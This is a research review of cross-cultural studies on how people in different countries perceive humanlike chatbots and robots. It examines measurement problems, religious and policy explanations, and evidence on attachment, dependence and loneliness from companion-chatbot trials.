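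Design may still have an effect in Egypt, India and Japan, although the experiment found no significant one there. Each version had only about 100 users per country, which the researchers calculate was enough to reliably detect effects of 0.4 or more. The effect in the whole sample was about 0.32. If it were exactly that size in every country, a sample this size would find it significant about 60% of the time, or in three or four of the six countries. The experiment found it in three. The results are therefore compatible with equal effects everywhere as well as with large cultural differences.

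The researchers measured trust by asking participants about it and by having them play a game for money. Each participant received 100 points and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot then chose how much to return. Someone who trusts the chatbot should send more.

People sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002). A further test indicated that any true effect was smaller than 0.2, which is decent evidence that it is close to zero. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either. But this was trust in a stranger after a brief chat about everyday things, and trust in a companion that someone has confided in for months could be very different.

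People who had the most humanlike chatbot did engage more, sending more messages than those who had the least humanlike one (d = 0.25). This may be partly because the chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, and each side encouraged the other. Sending more messages over a few minutes is very different from emotional dependence, but a company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising would want this kind of effect.

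### Brazil and Japan

The most quoted finding is that humanlike design had opposite effects in Brazil and Japan. In Brazil, it made people more eager to use the chatbot again, more engaged, more inclined to see it as a friend and, by their own account, more trusting. In Japan, it made people less eager to use the chatbot again, less inclined to see it as a friend and less trusting.

The Japanese reaction was to one of the four versions, which combined a humanlike presentation with a factual manner. The combination is strange because a chatbot with a human name and a casual, emoji-filled style would show no warmth. Language may have made it stranger, because Japanese marks politeness in its grammar and casual speech from a stranger can be rude. Users may have disliked this chatbot's manners more than humanlike machines in general.

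The researchers describe these country results as exploratory, with good reason. They estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five of these would come out significant by chance even if humanlike design had no effect on anyone. Chance is a less likely explanation in Brazil, where several results pointed the same way, but the outcomes overlap, since someone who enjoyed the chat will tend to rate everything higher.

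One suggestion is that people familiar with humanlike machines expect more of them and notice inauthenticity more quickly. This doesn't fit well with Folk, Wu and Heine's finding that Japanese participants reported no more exposure to advanced technology than Americans did.

Three of the four authors work for Google, and Schimmelpfennig did the research while working there. They write that the company had no role in the study's design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and they put the data online. Their call for culturally adapted rules instead of "blanket restrictions" on humanlike design would suit any company that sells chatbots, but Google's involvement is no reason to doubt the measurements.

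 The conclusion does lean heavily on the differences between countries, though, and those are the weakest part of the data.

### Judging other people's conversations

*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), a larger experiment, found no cultural differences in how people react to humanlike behavior. In it, 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria rated conversations between a user and a chatbot. Díaz also worked on the ten-country study, and all three researchers have Google affiliations.

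A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote both sides of the 2,240 conversations, though the raters did not know they were artificial. In most of them the chatbot showed one of 13 companionship behaviors, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming to have emotions or calling the user "my darling". The researchers compared these with plain conversations.

Indians and Nigerians trusted the chatbots more than Americans did, regardless of how the chatbots behaved, and Nigerians also found them more likable and humanlike. This agrees with the live conversations, where India and Nigeria were in the upper group. Americans and Britons gave similar ratings. But companionship behavior slightly lowered liking, trust and perceived humanlikeness, by amounts that did not differ significantly between the four countries. Claims of a romantic relationship with the user lowered all four ratings.

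Anthis and colleagues had about 900 people per country on average, which gave them a better chance than the ten-country team of finding cultural differences in these reactions. But they included no East Asian country, so their result does not bear directly on Japan or China.

The drop in ratings also suggests that watching a conversation is different from having one. People may find a chatbot's endearment embarrassing to read in someone else's chat but pleasant to receive. Folk, Wu and Heine's questions about Participant A have the same limitation.

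### Chatbots in everyday use

Because the live experiment left out China, the best evidence on Chinese users comes from what they write and report about the chatbots they already use. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 754,000 American posts on Twitter and 199,000 Chinese posts on Weibo, a similar platform, from July 2017 to January 2023. Software sorted the posts into topics, which the researchers grouped into themes.

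In China, 16.8% of the posts were about social interaction with a chatbot or voice assistant, such as joking or flirting with it, compared with 3.7% in the United States. Another 10.9% of the Chinese posts were about practical tasks, such as setting an alarm, compared with 44.2% of the American ones. Chinese users often interacted socially even with assistants such as Siri, which Apple designed for practical tasks.

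People post what they think will interest others, so these shares may not match what they do in private. Nearly all the posts also predate ChatGPT, which came out two months before the end of the data.

Liu and colleagues also measured how closely words for chatbots were associated with words for warmth, competence and positive feeling. Chinese posts were more positive in tone (0.27 against 0.02, on a scale from −2 to 2), while American posts associated chatbots more with warmth and competence. The competence result looks unreliable, because it evidently depends on which words are used to represent chatbots. The overall American competence score was strongly positive (1.23), but the score was negative for every type of product scored separately, from voice assistants to companions.

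The comparison of companion chatbots is even less reliable, because it covers only one product per country. Xiaoice, a Chinese companion originally from Microsoft, scored higher than Replika on warmth, competence and positive feeling. The difference could be due to the countries or to the products.

Scherr, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the use of AI chatbots as context alignment*, surveyed 5,096 chatbot users in summer 2024, about 1,000 each in mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, Germany and the United States. Participants rated the chatbot they used most on features such as writing help and emotional assistance. The questions on emotional assistance included whether expressing personal thoughts to the chatbot brought relief and comfort.

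Mainland Chinese users gave the highest ratings, especially for emotional assistance, followed by users in Hong Kong. Germans and Japanese were the least enthusiastic overall, and Americans were in between. The Japanese and Germans also used chatbots least often, averaging 5.1 and 5.3 on a seven-point frequency scale, compared with 6.3 in mainland China. As in the live experiment, Japan was closer to Germany than to China.

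The participants were all chatbot users from online panels, so they did not represent their countries, and people who dislike chatbots were missing. They also rated different products. More than a third of the mainland Chinese users mostly used Xiao AI, a voice assistant similar to Siri, while ChatGPT was the most popular everywhere else. It is therefore unclear how much of the Chinese enthusiasm is due to the chatbots rather than the people.

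Scherr and colleagues also looked at where people used chatbots, such as at home or at work. Only 5 to 10% of the variation was between the five regions studied, and most of it was among people living in the same region. Men rated emotional assistance higher than women did in Germany, the United States and Hong Kong, but women rated it higher in mainland China.

Chin and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 150,000 real conversations with the social chatbot SimSimi. Users in five Asian countries, including Indonesia and India, talked about depression in more emotional terms than users in Canada, Britain and the United States. The Western users more often shared sensitive thoughts about mental health or death. Both groups seem to have confided in the chatbot, which doesn't fit the idea that Westerners see chatbots only as tools.

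### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys suggest that using chatbots for emotional support is now common in the West. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in May 2026. A third of them, or about one American adult in eleven, considered it a friend.

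According to the Pew Research Center report *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026), more Americans think chatbots hurt people who turn to them for social and mental health support than think they help.

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries about using AI for emotional support. Britain and the United States stood out for high adoption and enthusiasm. Among personal characteristics, socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor of use, and better-off people were more likely to use AI this way. Adoption was also higher among people aged 25 to 44, married people and religious people. This profile doesn't fit the image of a lonely person with nobody else to talk to, although a survey of who uses AI for support can't show who comes to depend on it.

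Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) covers a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies, including the United States, Japan, Germany and Britain. Almost half of the young adults thought AI romantic companionship would improve human happiness over the next decade, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over.

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in several parts of the world, 33% had an AI companion (Slashdot, *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had a human friend too.

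Global figures depend heavily on the question. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that two-thirds use AI for emotional support every month. That is more than double the American figure from Elon, though differences in wording and recruitment could explain much of the gap. Agnew, the project's research director, writes that nearly one person in five finds a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, and that more than one in ten would consider having one.

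*Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, a recent study of Chinese users, found that many did not keep their AI companions secret. Some introduced them to friends or invited friends to try the app together. Many also wanted the companion to help them learn things, correct faults in their character or improve their social skills. The study contrasts this with Western users, but it had no Western participants and bases the comparison on earlier research.

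There is much less evidence on South Korea, despite the success of Korean companion apps. The ten-country study had 100 Korean participants and left South Korea out of its second experiment. Neither Folk, Wu and Heine nor Scherr and colleagues included the country.

### Why the results for Japan differ

Folk, Wu and Heine asked people what they expected, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked them about a conversation they had just had. People often predict their own enjoyment badly, and Folk, Wu and Heine acknowledge that East Asians might look forward to a chatbot more than Americans do and then enjoy it no more. The live experiment can't confirm this because the researchers did not ask participants what they expected beforehand.

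The two teams also asked about different things, since Folk, Wu and Heine's scale concerned technology in general and the live participants rated one chatbot. A person can believe that machines have some inner life and still find GPT-4o stiff. Similarly, Japanese participants credited robots with more of a soul than Americans did, but were not more comfortable with them overall.

The quality of the chatbot's Japanese may also have affected the ratings. Participants in the live study mentioned the flow of the conversation more than anything else when they explained their ratings, so clumsy phrasing would have lowered them. The coding of these answers was rough, however, since two human coders agreed only weakly. Poor language skills also can't explain the whole ranking, because people who chatted in Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian gave high ratings, and there is no obvious reason for GPT-4o to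 be better at those languages than at Japanese.

The studies also disagree partly because they compared Japan with different countries. Folk, Wu and Heine compared it with the United States and China, and Japan came out between them on anthropomorphism. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared it with nine countries, not including China, and participants in six of them rated the chatbot much higher than Japanese participants did. Both papers would be right if Japan were slightly above the United States and well below Indonesia. With only 100 Japanese and 200 American participants, the live study would probably have missed a difference between those two countries of less than a third of a standard deviation.

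## Where the differences come from

Most studies find a link between people's culture and how far they treat robots as human, but the direction varies from study to study, according to the review *How culture modulates anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction*. Researchers who think the differences are real usually attribute them to religious tradition, familiarity with the technology, or what governments and the media have told people about it. Part of the measured difference may also come from the questionnaires rather than from culture.

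### Answering habits

A response style is a habit of answering that has little to do with the question. Some people agree with almost any statement, some prefer the ends of a scale, and others stay near the middle. *Assessing mathematics anxiety with the AMAS*, a study of a maths questionnaire in four countries, lists answering "yes" or "no" regardless of the question as a known problem. If a habit is more common in one country than another, the countries' averages will differ in a way that looks like a difference of opinion.

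The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale does little to correct for a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Its three statements about robots with emotions are all favorable, and nearly all the others are unfavorable. Someone who agrees with everything therefore scores as worried about robots in general but fond of emotional ones.

Japanese respondents often choose answers near the middle of the scale, but this can't turn a favorable average into an unfavorable one. People can also give high ratings out of habit, which might explain why Indians and Nigerians reported trusting chatbots more than Americans did, regardless of how the chatbots behaved.

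Researchers can remove much of this by also asking about something else and subtracting those answers. The questions about a human partner served that purpose in the survey of American, Japanese and Chinese adults, where the Japanese approved more than the Americans whoever the partner was.

The reference-group effect can hide a real difference. When people describe themselves, they compare themselves with those around them. A Dutch man 1.83 meters tall will probably say he is of average height, but he would call himself tall if he had grown up in Indonesia. The same survey invited this kind of comparison by having people rate their daily exposure to advanced technology from "None at all" to "A lot". The Japanese and the Americans gave similar answers, but that is weak evidence that their exposure is similar.

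### Whether the questions mean the same thing

Translation can also create differences. *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, a survey of Americans and Japanese by Ikari, Sato and colleagues, prints its questions in both languages in an appendix. In one English item, a schoolgirl fires a pellet gun at a robot, while the Japanese version has "a person" fire it. People may forgive a schoolgirl more easily. The main text quotes the English item with "a person", so the mismatch may be only in the appendix. Even if it was in the survey itself, one item out of 13 would not matter much.

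Words that translate correctly but suggest different things are harder to deal with. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* gives the example of asking whether a robot has a mind. Where people think of minds as something human, this is close to asking how much the robot resembles a person. Elsewhere, it is closer to asking whether the robot can think and have emotions. Japanese and American respondents who both say "yes" would then be answering different questions.

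Statisticians check for such problems by testing measurement invariance. They model each answer roughly like this:

answer = baseline + weight × attitude + noise

The baseline is the answer a person with a neutral attitude would give, and the weight is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude. *Interdependent = Compassionate?*, which compares Americans and Japanese on other questionnaires, describes the usual three levels of measurement invariance. Configural invariance means the same questions belong together in both countries, metric invariance means the weights are also equal, and scalar invariance means the baselines are equal too.

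Comparing national averages requires all three. For example, if people in one country are shyer in public, they will agree more with the statement about feeling nervous when operating a robot in front of other people, even if they like robots just as much. If shyness raised the baseline for that statement by half a point, the average over the scale's 14 statements would rise by only about 0.04. A habit that raised every answer by that much would raise the average by the full half point.

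The main scales have done poorly on these tests. Pochwatko, Giger and Róża report in *Polish Version of the Negative Attitude Toward Robots Scale (NARS-PL)* that researchers using the scale with a British sample had to drop three of its 14 statements, and that the rest grouped differently from the original. In Portugal, the statements formed two groups instead of three. The scale thus failed at the configural level in both countries, although the Chinese version in *Heterogeneity of Attitudes toward Robots in Healthcare among the Chinese Public* kept the original three groups.

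The scale's reliability, meaning how consistently its statements measure one thing, also varies, with 1 being perfect. For the three statements about robots with emotions, Diana and colleagues estimated it at 0.64 for the Dutch and 0.81 for the Japanese in their first experiment, and at 0.78 and 0.63 in their second. Three statements are evidently too few to give a steady measurement in either country, and these three are the ones most relevant to companion AI.

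*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) tested a newer scale on 927 people in three languages. The scale passed the configural and metric invariance tests but not the scalar one, so a difference between the average scores in two languages could come entirely from the wording.

Ikari and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, for their scales. The values are nearly identical in the two countries, but alpha doesn't detect unequal baselines. Tests for unequal baselines require several questions, so researchers can't run them on the rating of GPT-4o as humanlike, which comes from a single question.

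If the test fails, the averages can't establish a difference, though the difference may still be real. This is a serious problem for gaps as small as a fifth of the typical spread, such as the one between Germans and Japanese on cleaning robots. Larger gaps are less likely to come from wording alone.

### How far apart two groups of countries are

One of the larger gaps is the one that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found between six countries, where GPT-4o averaged 3.98 for being humanlike, and four others, where it averaged 3.29. The standard deviations, which measure the typical spread of individual scores, were 1.19 and 1.25. Combining them gives about 1.22, so:

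d = (3.98 − 3.29) / 1.22 ≈ 0.57

Psychologists would call this a medium-sized effect. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the two curves would share about 78% of their area. (The formula is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point.) About 29% of people in the lower group would rate the chatbot above the upper group's average. The difference between the two groups of countries accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. The other 93% is variation within each group, including differences between its countries. These figures are approximate, since the real scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

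The gap is also somewhat too large, because the researchers identified the two groups after seeing the scores. Even if people in all ten countries had the same opinion, the averages would differ a little by chance, since each rests on about 100 people. Sorting the countries by score and comparing the top six with the bottom four would then produce a gap of about 0.18 points, so sorting can explain part of the observed 0.69-point gap, but not most of it.

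A habit of giving moderate answers in the lower-scoring group doesn't seem to explain the difference either. That habit would have bunched the group's scores together, but they are slightly more spread out than the higher-scoring group's. The higher-scoring group may still have rated generously.

Even with an overlap of 78%, a modest gap between averages can become a large one at the extremes. If a trait followed a bell curve in two populations whose averages were 0.57 standard deviations apart, about 8% of one would be beyond a point that only 2% of the other reached. The ratings can't show whether this happens with chatbots, because the scale stops at 5.

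### Animism and the place of humans

Yam and colleagues give the fullest version of the religious explanation. They argue that early societies in both East and West probably believed that spirits animated the natural world. Buddhism and Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, kept the idea that humans live alongside such spirits. Christianity ranked everything in a "great chain of being" that ran from rocks through plants, animals and humans up to angels and God. As belief in God weakened, Westerners kept the high rank of humans and came to see them as the only things valuable in themselves, a view called anthropocentrism.

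On this account, people in Japan can see a robot as part of the natural world like anything else, while people in the West see it as an outsider. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. A clever machine also threatens the belief that humans are special.

Yam and colleagues cite research on China to show that such old differences can last. People from regions that historically grew rice still think differently from people in wheat-growing regions. They also compare a robot called Mindar, which delivers sermons at a 400-year-old temple in Japan, with a robot that a Protestant church in Germany introduced in 2017 to read out blessings. The German idea has not spread. Two robots are not much evidence, and Yam and colleagues think that robot preachers may go out of fashion in Japan too. They acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested.

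Ikari and colleagues published the largest direct test in 2023, a survey of 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots, then rated how acceptable it was to mistreat one in 13 scenarios, such as leaving it out in the rain, hitting it to make an audience laugh, or telling it that it was too ugly to stand at an entrance. The researchers called disapproval of such acts "moral care" and also measured religious belief, anthropocentrism and animism. The animism score combined habits such as feeling attached to objects with a standard questionnaire on anthropomorphism.

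The Japanese disapproved more (effect size 0.54). But the two countries had almost the same animism scores (d = 0.02), so greater animism can't be why the Japanese cared more about robots.

The relationship between animism and moral care did differ. In Japan, people with higher animism scores disapproved more of mistreating robots, while in the United States they disapproved slightly less. This suggests a subtler version of the religious account, in which people in both countries are about equally inclined to see life in objects, but the Japanese more readily extend this to robots. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* reports broadly similar results from a comparison of 313 people. Koreans and Japanese scored higher on animism than Germans and Americans, but region accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Animism was associated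 with seeing a robot as closer to human among the Westerners, and with explaining the robot's behavior by its thoughts and wishes among the East Asians.

Ikari and colleagues conclude that anthropocentrism was the main driver of the difference in moral care, but their figures don't support such a large role. Anthropocentrism was 0.34 standard deviations higher in the United States. Even there, where the relationship was stronger, an increase of one standard deviation in anthropocentrism was associated with only 0.22 less moral care. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.07, about a seventh of the difference between the countries.

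The rest could come from some other cultural difference or from answering habits. On seven of the eight measures in the main comparison, the Japanese scores were less spread out than the American ones. A preference for moderate answers would produce this pattern, but so would real agreement among the Japanese respondents. The survey also had no baseline questions about mistreating a car or a person, so nobody can tell how much of the disapproval is specific to robots. Someone might, for example, think it wrong to leave a robot in the rain because that wastes an expensive object.

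Other results on animism conflict. The survey of American, Japanese and Chinese adults found higher animism and general anthropomorphism in both Asian countries than in the United States. It apparently used the same anthropomorphism questionnaire as Ikari and colleagues, but differences in the samples may explain the disagreement. The survey recruited Americans through one online panel company and Japanese and Chinese participants through another, whereas Ikari and colleagues used one company for both countries and had several times as many participants. Among the students in Canada, those of East Asian and European descent did not differ significantly in animism, even though the East Asian students were keener on chatbots.

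Western countries also differ from one another. *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades* reports scores on a short version of the questionnaire for about 100 people each in Germany, Canada and Denmark. Germans averaged 38.4 out of 90, Canadians 34.3 and Danes 33.3. The gap between Germany and Denmark, neighbors with a similar religious history, has an effect size of about 0.46. Ikari and colleagues found an effect size of about 0.03 between the United States and Japan on the full questionnaire.

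The live conversations are an even bigger problem for the religious account. Ikari and colleagues describe Christianity, Judaism and Islam as human-centered religions. Most people in Egypt and Indonesia are Muslim, and most in Brazil and Mexico are Christian, yet participants there found GPT-4o more humanlike than participants in Japan did. Many people in these four countries also believe in spirits, but a religious account that used those beliefs to explain the result would fit almost any ranking of countries.

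### Familiarity

Familiarity with machines could make people anthropomorphize them less but like them more. According to the three-factor theory, people fall back on what they know about humans when they don't understand a machine, so experience should reduce anthropomorphism. People also tend to like things more the more often they encounter them, so experience should make them more favorable. A country with many robots might therefore have people who like them a lot and see little that is human in them.

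Yam and colleagues favor the second effect as a partial explanation of Asian enthusiasm. They point out that Asia has more robots per person than Europe or the Americas, and cite a 2010 experiment in which Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Koreans did. The proposed reason was that Germans knew mostly industrial robots, such as welding arms.

Other comparisons don't fit this pattern. Yam and colleagues also cite one in which Japanese and Europeans had similar attitudes toward robots and similar levels of fear. The Japanese had seen more robots in the media but had met fewer in person. Yam and colleagues suggest that contact can also disappoint people by showing them what robots can't do, and that the quality of contact may matter more than the amount.

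Ikari and colleagues found no difference between Americans and Japanese in exposure to robots, including those in films and books. In the earlier comparison of university faculty, the Japanese had reported far more exposure. The new sample was much broader, and robots may have become more common in both countries in the meantime. Ikari and colleagues also wonder whether Japanese respondents forgot to count characters such as Doraemon, a robot cat from a popular cartoon, because he behaves so much like a person.

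Across the two countries combined, people with more experience of robots expressed slightly less moral care for them. This may be because familiarity makes robots seem more like machines, or because people who build or operate robots get used to seeing them handled roughly.

For chatbots, the live experiment found no difference in ratings between frequent and infrequent users of AI. Surveys like these can't show whether familiarity changes ratings, because people who like chatbots will use them more. Testing the familiarity account would require following the same people over several years, or at least repeating the ten-country experiment with the same questions. If novelty explains the high ratings in Indonesia or Nigeria, they should fall as chatbots become ordinary there.

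### Robots as a national project

Some scholars of technology think that officials, companies and engineers partly constructed Japan's affection for robots, which many Japanese and foreign writers treat as a product of its traditions. Selma Šabanović, who studies the social side of robotics, made this case in 2014. As Ikari and colleagues summarize it, Japan's identity as a "robot nation" may come from deliberate policy and communication. Roboticists and officials choose parts of the past, such as mechanical dolls from the 17th to 19th centuries or the cartoon hero Astro Boy, and present modern robots as a natural continuation of them.

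In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson puts more emphasis on politics. In 2007 the Japanese government published Innovation 25, a plan for the country in 2025 that featured an imaginary family living with a household robot. Robertson argues that officials promoted robots as a way to deal with an aging and shrinking population without admitting many foreign workers, and that the plan idealized the traditional family, including women's role in it.

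Yam and colleagues accept much of this history but interpret it differently. They agree that the Japanese government has long promoted social robots and that the media supported it with stories of friendly machines, while Western audiences saw hostile ones in films such as *The Terminator*. They think animist beliefs probably helped the friendly stories flourish. They also cite Mateja Kovacic to show that the national strategy has become part of how Japanese people see themselves.

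These accounts are hard to tell apart with a questionnaire, because the official story itself draws on animism. A Japanese person who says that robots may have a soul could be expressing a religious tradition, repeating an idea from television, or both. Ikari and colleagues accept that policy and publicity might explain why moral care for robots is higher in Japan, but add that this can't explain why Americans who put humans first care less about robots than other Americans do.

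The constructed story seems to explain Japan's reputation better than it explains Japanese attitudes. If decades of promotion had changed people's minds, surveys since 2005 would probably have found an unusual fondness for robots in Japan, but most have not. The reputation persisted despite those surveys, which is easier to understand if governments, companies and journalists kept repeating it. Japanese people who feel warmly toward robots can still be sincere, since people often hold beliefs that somebody once had an interest in spreading.

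### Why the cause matters to a lawmaker

Two countries might report the same gap in how human a chatbot seems and still need different policies, depending on what produced it.

| Cause of the gap | How long it would last | What it calls for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire or answering habits | No real gap exists | Better measurement before anyone relies on the gap |
| Religious or cultural tradition | Possibly generations | A permanent rule might reasonably take account of it |
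| Unfamiliarity with chatbots | Perhaps a few years | A temporary rule with a date for review |
| Official promotion and media stories | Uncertain, since beliefs can outlast a campaign | A look at the government's own messages as well as the companies' |

Misjudging where a difference comes from could lead to bad regulation. Officials in Japan might take the country's reputation as proof that its people are used to humanlike machines and need less protection. If the reputation came mainly from publicity, this would leave vulnerable users without enough protection. A country where chatbots are new could make the opposite mistake and write a strict permanent rule for a reaction that wears off before the rule is fully in force.

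Among the East Asian students in Canada, those born there were slightly less keen on chatbots than those born elsewhere. If growing up in Canada caused this gap, attitudes to chatbots can change within a generation, which counts against treating them as a fixed feature of a people with an animist past. But religious traditions can also weaken within a generation in a new country, so the result doesn't rule out a religious origin.

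The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers had not planned it, and only some of the students reported their birthplace. Students born abroad may also differ in ways that have little to do with upbringing. Some may be lonelier because they recently left their friends behind, which would make any conversation more attractive. Others may already have used Xiaoice or a similar companion in China, and familiarity could explain the difference. A survey that recorded age at arrival, loneliness and earlier chatbot use could separate these possibilities fairly easily, because all the participants would live under the same laws and could answer in the same language.

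## Whether seeing a chatbot as human leads to harm, and for whom

The usual account of how seeing a chatbot as human could lead to harm starts with humanlike cues, which make people feel understood, so they tell the chatbot more about themselves and grow attached to it. Some then come to depend on it, spend less time with other people and end up worse off. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) maps many such causal paths and calls them hypotheses that still need testing. There is now good experimental evidence for the early steps, but much less for the later ones.

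### From humanlike design to attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest experiment. In it, 2,028 adults in Britain, representative of the census, chatted with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". They did this with steering vectors, which change a model's internal activity directly instead of giving it written instructions. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person one version and either emotional and personal topics or British political ones.

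The table shows how much higher people scored with the warm versions than with the cold ones, on scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
| --- | --- |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
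| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |

Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, these differences are good evidence that humanlike behavior causes both anthropomorphism and attachment. They don't show that the anthropomorphism caused the attachment, since the warm versions could have caused each separately.

Warmth had little effect on disclosure, perhaps because people were already comfortable sharing personal information (their comfort averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions). The topic mattered more, as discussing emotional matters rather than politics raised reliance by 8.6 points and comfort with disclosure by 6.7. A rule that limited only a chatbot's warmth would therefore not address one of the main causes of reliance.

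*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a three-week study that varied how much a chatbot revealed about itself. Users disclosed more and felt closer to the chatbot when it revealed more.

Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, and that the warmest version put people off. A pattern like this could explain why the same design seemed to attract Brazilians and repel Japanese people in the six-country experiment. If Japanese users prefer less warmth than Brazilians do, one design change could bring the chatbot closer to Brazilian preferences and further from Japanese ones. This is speculation, but repeating the British trial in both countries would test it.

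### From attachment to dependence

People can be fond of a chatbot, or miss it, without depending on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes the two by how strongly people rely on the chatbot to manage distress and whether they keep control over their use. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the available evidence does not establish even severe reliance as a clinical disorder.

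Kirk and colleagues looked for an early sign of dependence seen in addiction, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. The warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. Over the month, sadness rose and enjoyment fell for 23% of participants, which the researchers classified as wanting the chatbot more and liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the researchers combined warmth with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

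The sorting was crude because it put everyone into one of four groups and counted a slight change over time the same as a large one. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Many people are sad when something pleasant ends, and that sadness doesn't mean they would have trouble stopping.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested habit formation by randomly assigning 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the Replika group had continued, compared with 62% of the word game group. But participants had not chosen Replika, and people who seek out a companion may find it much harder to give up.

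The best evidence linking anthropomorphism to dependence comes from China. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 666 adults, recruited mostly through online communities of companion users. Participants rated how human their AI seemed and answered questions about dependence, such as whether they had tried and failed to cut down or felt anxious without it. The two scores correlated at 0.56, which is high for a survey of this kind.

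Some of the link between seeing an AI companion as human and depending on it probably comes from overlap in the survey questions. The anthropomorphism questionnaire asked whether the AI seemed to understand and truly care about the user, and one of the six dependence statements was "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person". Someone who felt understood would score higher on both, whether or not they had any trouble stopping. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have inflated the results. The survey was also conducted at only one point in time, so dependence could have made people see their companions as more human.

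Other studies of dependence have similar problems. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence, such as needing a chatbot to get work done. Much of the evidence on Replika comes from Reddit posts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such posts can document forms of harm but can't show how common those harms are or whether the chatbot caused them.

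### Loneliness and time with other people

A single conversation with a companion seems to help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The improvement came from users "feeling heard", the same feeling that supposedly starts them on the way to dependence.

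Over weeks, the results depend partly on what the chatbot is compared with. The same review describes a six-week study in which the wellbeing of college students with a wellness companion improved relative to that of students without the app. According to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, people who used Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a control group after one, three and five months. But in a trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 new university students texted a randomly chosen student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks, and only those who texted a person became less lonely. They had met their partner briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

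In the British trial, warm chatbots made people more attached within a month but on average neither improved nor damaged their mental health. The effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04 and not significant. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations).

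A rare harm could still exist. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely include no such case, and Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants for safety. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on loneliness or social health either, but with fewer than 80 people in each group at the end, their trial could reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or larger.

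Researchers from MIT and OpenAI also ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and varied whether the topics were personal. The first version of the paper reported that voice and topic affected loneliness and dependence, and news stories and later papers may still repeat this. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

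Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, so something else, such as a breakup, might have made some of them both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

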